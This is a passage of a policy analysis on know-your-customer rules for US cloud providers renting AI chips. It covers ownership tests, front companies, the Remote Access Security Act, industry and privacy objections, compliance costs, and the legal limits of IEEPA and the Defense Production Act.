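| Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company with thousands of small shareholders | Finds no one | Finds the parent |
| Delaware company that one person in Shanghai owns outright | Finds the owner | Finds no parent company |
| Delaware company with five investors in China, each holding 20 percent | Finds no one | Finds no parent company |
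| American-owned company secretly renting for a Chinese developer | Finds no foreign owner | Finds no foreign parent |

The ultimate-parent test is better at finding ordinary corporate subsidiaries, which are probably the most common way for a large Chinese company to operate in the United States, than at finding companies owned directly by individuals. The due-diligence duty partly makes up for this, because a data-centre operator that asks about any Chinese ownership should learn about the investors in the second and third rows. But learning about them would not by itself make the customer count as Chinese under the rule.

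Neither ownership test identifies the front company in the last row. The November rule can still cover it, because the rule applies to computing power provided directly or indirectly "to or for" a Chinese company. If a data centre operator knows that its customer is passing the capacity on to a Chinese company, it doesn't matter who owns the customer. BIS could use the same wording in a rule for American clouds, but a provider would still have to find out who the customer was acting for.

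### What a provider can learn about an American company

An American cloud provider can easily confirm that a company exists, but it can't look up the owners of most private companies in an official register. Companies register with states, many of which ask for little information. Someone who forms a limited liability company in Delaware must give the company's name and the address of an agent who can receive legal papers, but need not name its owners or managers. Companies listed on a stock exchange are much easier to check, because investors must generally disclose holdings above 5 percent.

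Congress tried to fill this gap for law enforcement by passing the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. The act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, and defined beneficial owners much as the 2024 cloud proposal did. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons. A Delaware company that a foreign investor set up to rent chips would therefore not have to report its owners to FinCEN.

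Cloud providers never had access to FinCEN's database, which limited the exemption's effect on them. The database was not public, though banks could consult it with a customer's consent when they had a legal duty to identify the customer's owners. The exemption did remove a record that investigators could have compared with a customer's statements to its provider. The act remains in force, so the Treasury could require domestic reports again, and Congress could let cloud providers use them.

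Without such a register, a provider has to start with what the customer tells it. It can ask for an ownership chart, shareholder records and identity documents, and compare them with commercial databases and the source of payment. It can also write into the contract that a false answer ends the service. These steps might catch a careless front company, or one whose owners are unwilling to sign a false statement. They are unlikely to expose a company whose American owner is real but has privately agreed to buy for someone else.

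The cost of renting the chips may be a better clue. At $5 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $33 million a year, and a provider would want to know how a new company with no obvious business could pay that.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate clouds inside the United States. It would treat remote access as a form of export, so BIS could require a licence when a Chinese company rented chips, whether the chips were in Virginia or Malaysia. According to Tan, if BIS issued rules under the act, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. Companies that broke the rules could face civil and criminal penalties.

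The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have approved it. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even if it became law, the act would not automatically require cloud providers to run KYC checks on American customers. BIS would first have to decide which remote access to restrict and what checks to require. Tan suggests starting with organizations on the Entity List and their affiliates, with compliance audits when a renter exceeds a compute threshold. Under that approach, an American company would matter mainly because a restricted user could gain access through it.

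But if BIS required a licence under the act and refused to grant one, a Chinese developer could no longer lawfully rent American chips in its own name. It would have much more reason to use an American front company, which would make the evasion argument for domestic checks stronger than the existing cases do.

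## Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) argued that BIS's proposal would lead providers to check American customers, whether or not BIS intended it. The coalition, which represents cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized, asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule in a filing of 29 April 2024. BIS had not proposed universal checks, so the coalition did not argue against them directly. But most of its objections would apply even more strongly to a universal rule, and many depend on how many customers a rule covers.

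### How a foreign-only rule could reach everyone

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reasoned that because anyone who signs up online might be foreign, a provider would have to verify every customer to be confident which ones were American. The coalition expected the vague standard of diligence and large penalties to lead well-funded providers to check customers more than necessary and to leave small providers facing constant legal uncertainty.

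The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of technology and telecommunications executives, concluded in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that no consistent method can separate foreign from domestic abusers quickly and accurately across large numbers of routine online transactions. Investigators can often tell them apart after an attack, but only with a lot of time and money.

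The coalition also feared that the rule would cover much more than rented servers. BIS defined cloud infrastructure as a service on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", without defining "predefined". In the rule's preamble, BIS included proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. On the broadest reading, people would have to identify themselves to start a blog or store family photos. The coalition rejected that reading but thought cautious companies might adopt it. The blog example seems far-fetched, but it is unclear whether BIS meant to include virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and encrypt the connection.

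The coalition's central argument is correct if a provider must be certain which customers are foreign, but the proposal required only "reasonable" diligence. The number of Americans a provider would have to check therefore depends on how many mistakes BIS would tolerate, and the coalition's own alternative would allow a great many.

### The coalition's alternative

If BIS went ahead anyway, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted safe harbours, which are practices that automatically count as compliance. They would be open to any provider whose policies or contracts let it suspend customers it suspected of illegal activity. Mass-market services for individuals and smaller businesses would be exempt from customer identification altogether. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American if any one of these was true:

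- the customer signed up from an IP address associated with the United States
- the billing address was in the United States
- the customer certified that it was a US person

The provider would not have to ask such a customer about its beneficial owners. It could also generally take a foreign individual's word about who they were.

Under these safe harbours, most Americans would never show an identity document, so a foreign-only rule would not become a rule for everyone. But a customer in Shanghai could pass as American by connecting through a VPN server in California, even with a Chinese billing address.

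The safe harbours would be even less useful against front companies, because one formed in Delaware could truthfully certify that it was a US person. If a single person in Shanghai owned the company outright, BIS's proposal would at least have identified that owner. Under the coalition's version, the provider would have no duty to ask who owned it. The Florida company in the chip-smuggling case would also qualify as a US person.

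BIS must therefore choose between a cheap rule that sorts only honest customers and a more expensive one that might find some dishonest ones, but it would not have to make the same choice for every customer. The coalition wanted compliance standards to reflect a service's computing power, and its exemption for mass-market services would remove most small accounts. BIS could accept a certification from ordinary customers and ask about ownership, funding and purpose only above a compute threshold.

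### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security and the coalition gave very different cost figures, partly because they were measuring different things.

| | BIS | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | Potentially more than 17,000 |
| Setting up a program | Two weeks of a manager's time | At least a year of engineering and more than $1 million for a small provider |
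| Checking one customer | 20 minutes, or about $39 | $500 to $4,500, based on banks |
| Total annualized cost | $270,672 to $171.7 million | No estimate |

The counts of firms differ because the definition is unclear. The coalition counted a census category for hosting and data processing instead of telecommunications resellers, and that category probably also includes many companies that do not rent out servers.

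BIS's $39 is the cost of 20 minutes of an operations manager's time, including overheads. Its upper estimate assumes that each of the 1,837 firms would check 1,000 new accounts a year:

- 1,837 × 1,000 × $38.94 ≈ $71.5 million

The lower estimate for the same work is $77,880, which pays for only 2,000 checks a year across the whole industry. That total is hard to believe, even if BIS was counting only foreign customers. The upper estimate also looks too low for the largest cloud companies, since it is based on 1,000 accounts per company, the same as for a small reseller. Verifying American customers too would further increase the number of checks.

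BIS mostly counted the hours managers and lawyers would spend. It did not estimate the cost of rebuilding sign-up pages, hiring identity-verification companies or losing customers who refused to give their details. The coalition's $1 million figure includes engineering, but it comes from one unnamed member. If all 1,837 firms spent that much, setting up the programs would cost about $1.8 billion, more than ten times BIS's highest annual total.

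The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking an ordinary cloud customer. They come from a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells KYC software to banks. According to the survey, a review took between 31 and 210 days. Almost all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 employees working on KYC, and most banks completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even if 500 employees completed 4,000 reviews, that is only eight each per month, so these were presumably complicated corporate clients. NSTAC also heard that people open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts, and it could not obtain data for a proper comparison. An automated check of a passport and a photograph typically costs a few dollars, so for individuals even BIS's $39 may be too high.

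The bank figures are more realistic for a company with several layers of ownership, but they are tiny compared with what a very large customer spends. Checking 500 such customers at $4,500 each would cost $2.25 million, while a single training run at Heim and Egan's threshold would cost about $350 million. A small provider with no customers near the threshold would not need a $1 million verification system, because it could rely on the usage records it already keeps for billing. Cost is therefore a strong objection to verifying every customer, but not to verifying only the largest.

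### Whether identity checks would reduce abuse

The coalition said there was no substantial evidence that the rule would improve security. It relied heavily on NSTAC's report, in which the committee found that verifying foreign customers, as the 2021 order proposed, "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure.

Its main reason was that the most dangerous hackers, including those who work for governments, are the best at appearing American. They can use hijacked American IP addresses, VPNs, and American phone numbers and street addresses. They can also break into a legitimate customer's servers, or move to uncooperative providers abroad. Several experts who briefed the committee expected identity checks to increase demand for stolen identities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes an existing criminal market in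 stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. A hacker who buys such an account avoids the sign-up check.

The committee heard from dozens of government and industry experts, but its evidence was thin. Nobody showed it a rigorous study of attempts to separate foreign from domestic abusers. One government official had no data on whether an identity requirement would be useful. Other officials thought it would make customer data more consistent and help them monitor threats.

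The committee was not neutral either, since executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the study and many of the people who worked on it came from companies that the rule would affect. The members approved the report unanimously in September 2023. According to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), Broadcom's representative made a more modest claim to the members, that KYC requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse.

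Other critics reached the same conclusion, but not always independently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC ineffective at scale and urged the department to consider the committee's findings. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF supported the order's goal but also expected its methods to fail. These comments show that much of the industry agreed with the committee, but they add little evidence that the committee was right.

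The finding is most convincing for skilled hackers and less so for careless criminals, who might give their real details or leave useful clues when they lie. BIS also wanted the records so that investigators could trace attackers afterwards. Industry experts told the committee that this benefit was unproven, which is fair, but nobody had disproved it.

Part of NSTAC's reasoning could support domestic coverage. It warned that stricter rules for foreigners would give foreign hackers more reason to look American, and it wanted measures against abuse to apply wherever the abuser came from. Some of the experts also feared that Europeans would see a foreign-only rule as discriminatory, an objection that a universal rule would largely avoid. But the committee did not recommend identity checks for everyone. It preferred to detect suspicious behaviour and wanted government and industry to agree on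 best practices before Commerce imposed any requirements.

BIS proposed an exemption for providers with good abuse-prevention systems. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology favoured developing this option. It asked BIS to define what such a system must include at a minimum, give providers time to build one, and follow a fair procedure before withdrawing an exemption.

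The committee was studying hackers who rent ordinary servers, so its finding is weak evidence about a rule for very large customers. A stolen identity may be enough to rent one server, but it is much less likely to go undetected through months of negotiation over thousands of chips. Front companies with real American owners would remain a problem.

### Privacy, surveillance and anonymous speech

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human-rights groups, objected to this rule on privacy grounds. It rejected the idea that cybersecurity depends on collecting people's personal information and forcing companies to disclose it, and warned that the rule would create large stores of personal data. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raises a similar concern about hacks and leaks,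 and predicts that providers would have to document every American to find the foreigners.

The risk from data breaches depends on what a provider keeps. Many providers already hold a customer's name, address and payment details. Universal verification could add copies of passports and driving licences, which are more useful to identity thieves. A breach at one provider might then give hackers the documents to pass another provider's checks.

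The Consumer Choice Center also argued that providers would have to notify law enforcement about customers without a court order or any suspicion of a crime, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. This overstates BIS's proposal, which would have required providers to report foreign customers' AI training but not to routinely send the government details about Americans. The Supreme Court upheld record-keeping requirements for banks in 1974 and has generally given limited protection to records that customers share with a business.

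The group's concern about the exemption is stronger. BIS would count voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in a provider's favor, so a provider that wanted an exemption would have a reason to hand over more information than the law required.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a fuller argument about anonymous speech than the Consumer Choice Center did. It pointed out that people under repressive governments rely on VPNs, forums and file storage, and might avoid services that required identification. Most of these people live abroad, so a foreign-only rule would already affect them. Covering domestic customers would also affect Americans, such as a whistleblower who rents a server to publish under a false name. The provider would not have to publish the whistleblower's real name, but a court could order the provider to reveal it.

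The concern that identity checks exclude people without documents is more familiar from other debates about online identification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has raised it against laws that make websites check visitors' ages. Its argument was not about the cloud rule, which would have let providers verify people without documents and required a way for legitimate customers to challenge a failed check. But the rule could still have excluded some people. For example, an immigrant without legal status counts as a US person while in the country but might find it difficult to prove either identity or location.

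A high compute threshold would address most of these objections, because whistleblowers and ordinary users do not rent thousands of AI chips. The remaining loss of privacy would fall on the directors, managers and owners of large customers. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect more sensitive information about each of them than BIS proposed, but it would cover far fewer people. Companies may also object to disclosing their investors, since the coalition described ownership information as commercially sensitive.

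### The limits of IEEPA

The legal objection would remain even if a rule covered only very large customers, because it doesn't depend on the size of the contract. IEEPA gives the president power over transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". When an American company with no foreign owners rents a server from another American company for its own use, there is no obvious foreign interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition therefore argued that BIS had no authority to regulate such transactions.

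The coalition also cited a part of IEEPA that prevents the president from regulating the exchange of information across borders, even indirectly. Federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The exception might protect VPNs, but it is a weaker argument against rules on renting AI chips. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) described a broader worry among legal scholars that overusing IEEPA could provoke a court challenge and damage the sanctions that depend on it.

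The best answer to this objection is that BIS needs some information about Americans to enforce a rule on foreigners. IEEPA lets the president require any person to keep records and supply information about transactions covered by the law, and other information needed to enforce it. Asking every customer whether they are American, and checking suspicious answers, seems a reasonable use of that power. Many companies already screen American customers to avoid breaking sanctions based on IEEPA.

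Courts have also read "interest" broadly. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that IEEPA could reach property legally owned by an American charity if a foreigner had a beneficial interest in it. On that reading, the law could cover a Delaware company secretly renting chips for a Chinese developer.

This answer weakens as the checks become more demanding. It supports asking customers who they are acting for, and perhaps verifying the response for very large customers, where a hidden foreign buyer would matter most. Checks meant to find Americans building dangerous AI for themselves would need a different justification. Courts may also be unwilling to read IEEPA broadly, since the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs.

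### Other legal authority

The Defense Production Act does not have the same foreign-interest requirement. It lets the president collect information from American companies about the industries that support national defence. President Biden used it in Order 14110 to require AI developers to report on themselves. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from American developers and owners of large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule.

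A future president could try to use the act to make cloud providers report their largest customers, including American ones. It is much less clear that a power to collect information would let Commerce order providers to verify those customers or refuse to serve them. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so it would be an uncertain basis for a permanent program.

A new statute would be legally safer than relying on IEEPA. Congress can regulate cloud services sold across state lines, and it has already required identity checks on Americans in banking. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens a bank account. A cloud law could set similar standards for customers above a compute threshold, limit the data that providers keep, and specify when providers could rely on a customer's own statements. It would settle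 the dispute over IEEPA, although opponents could still challenge it under the First and Fourth Amendments.
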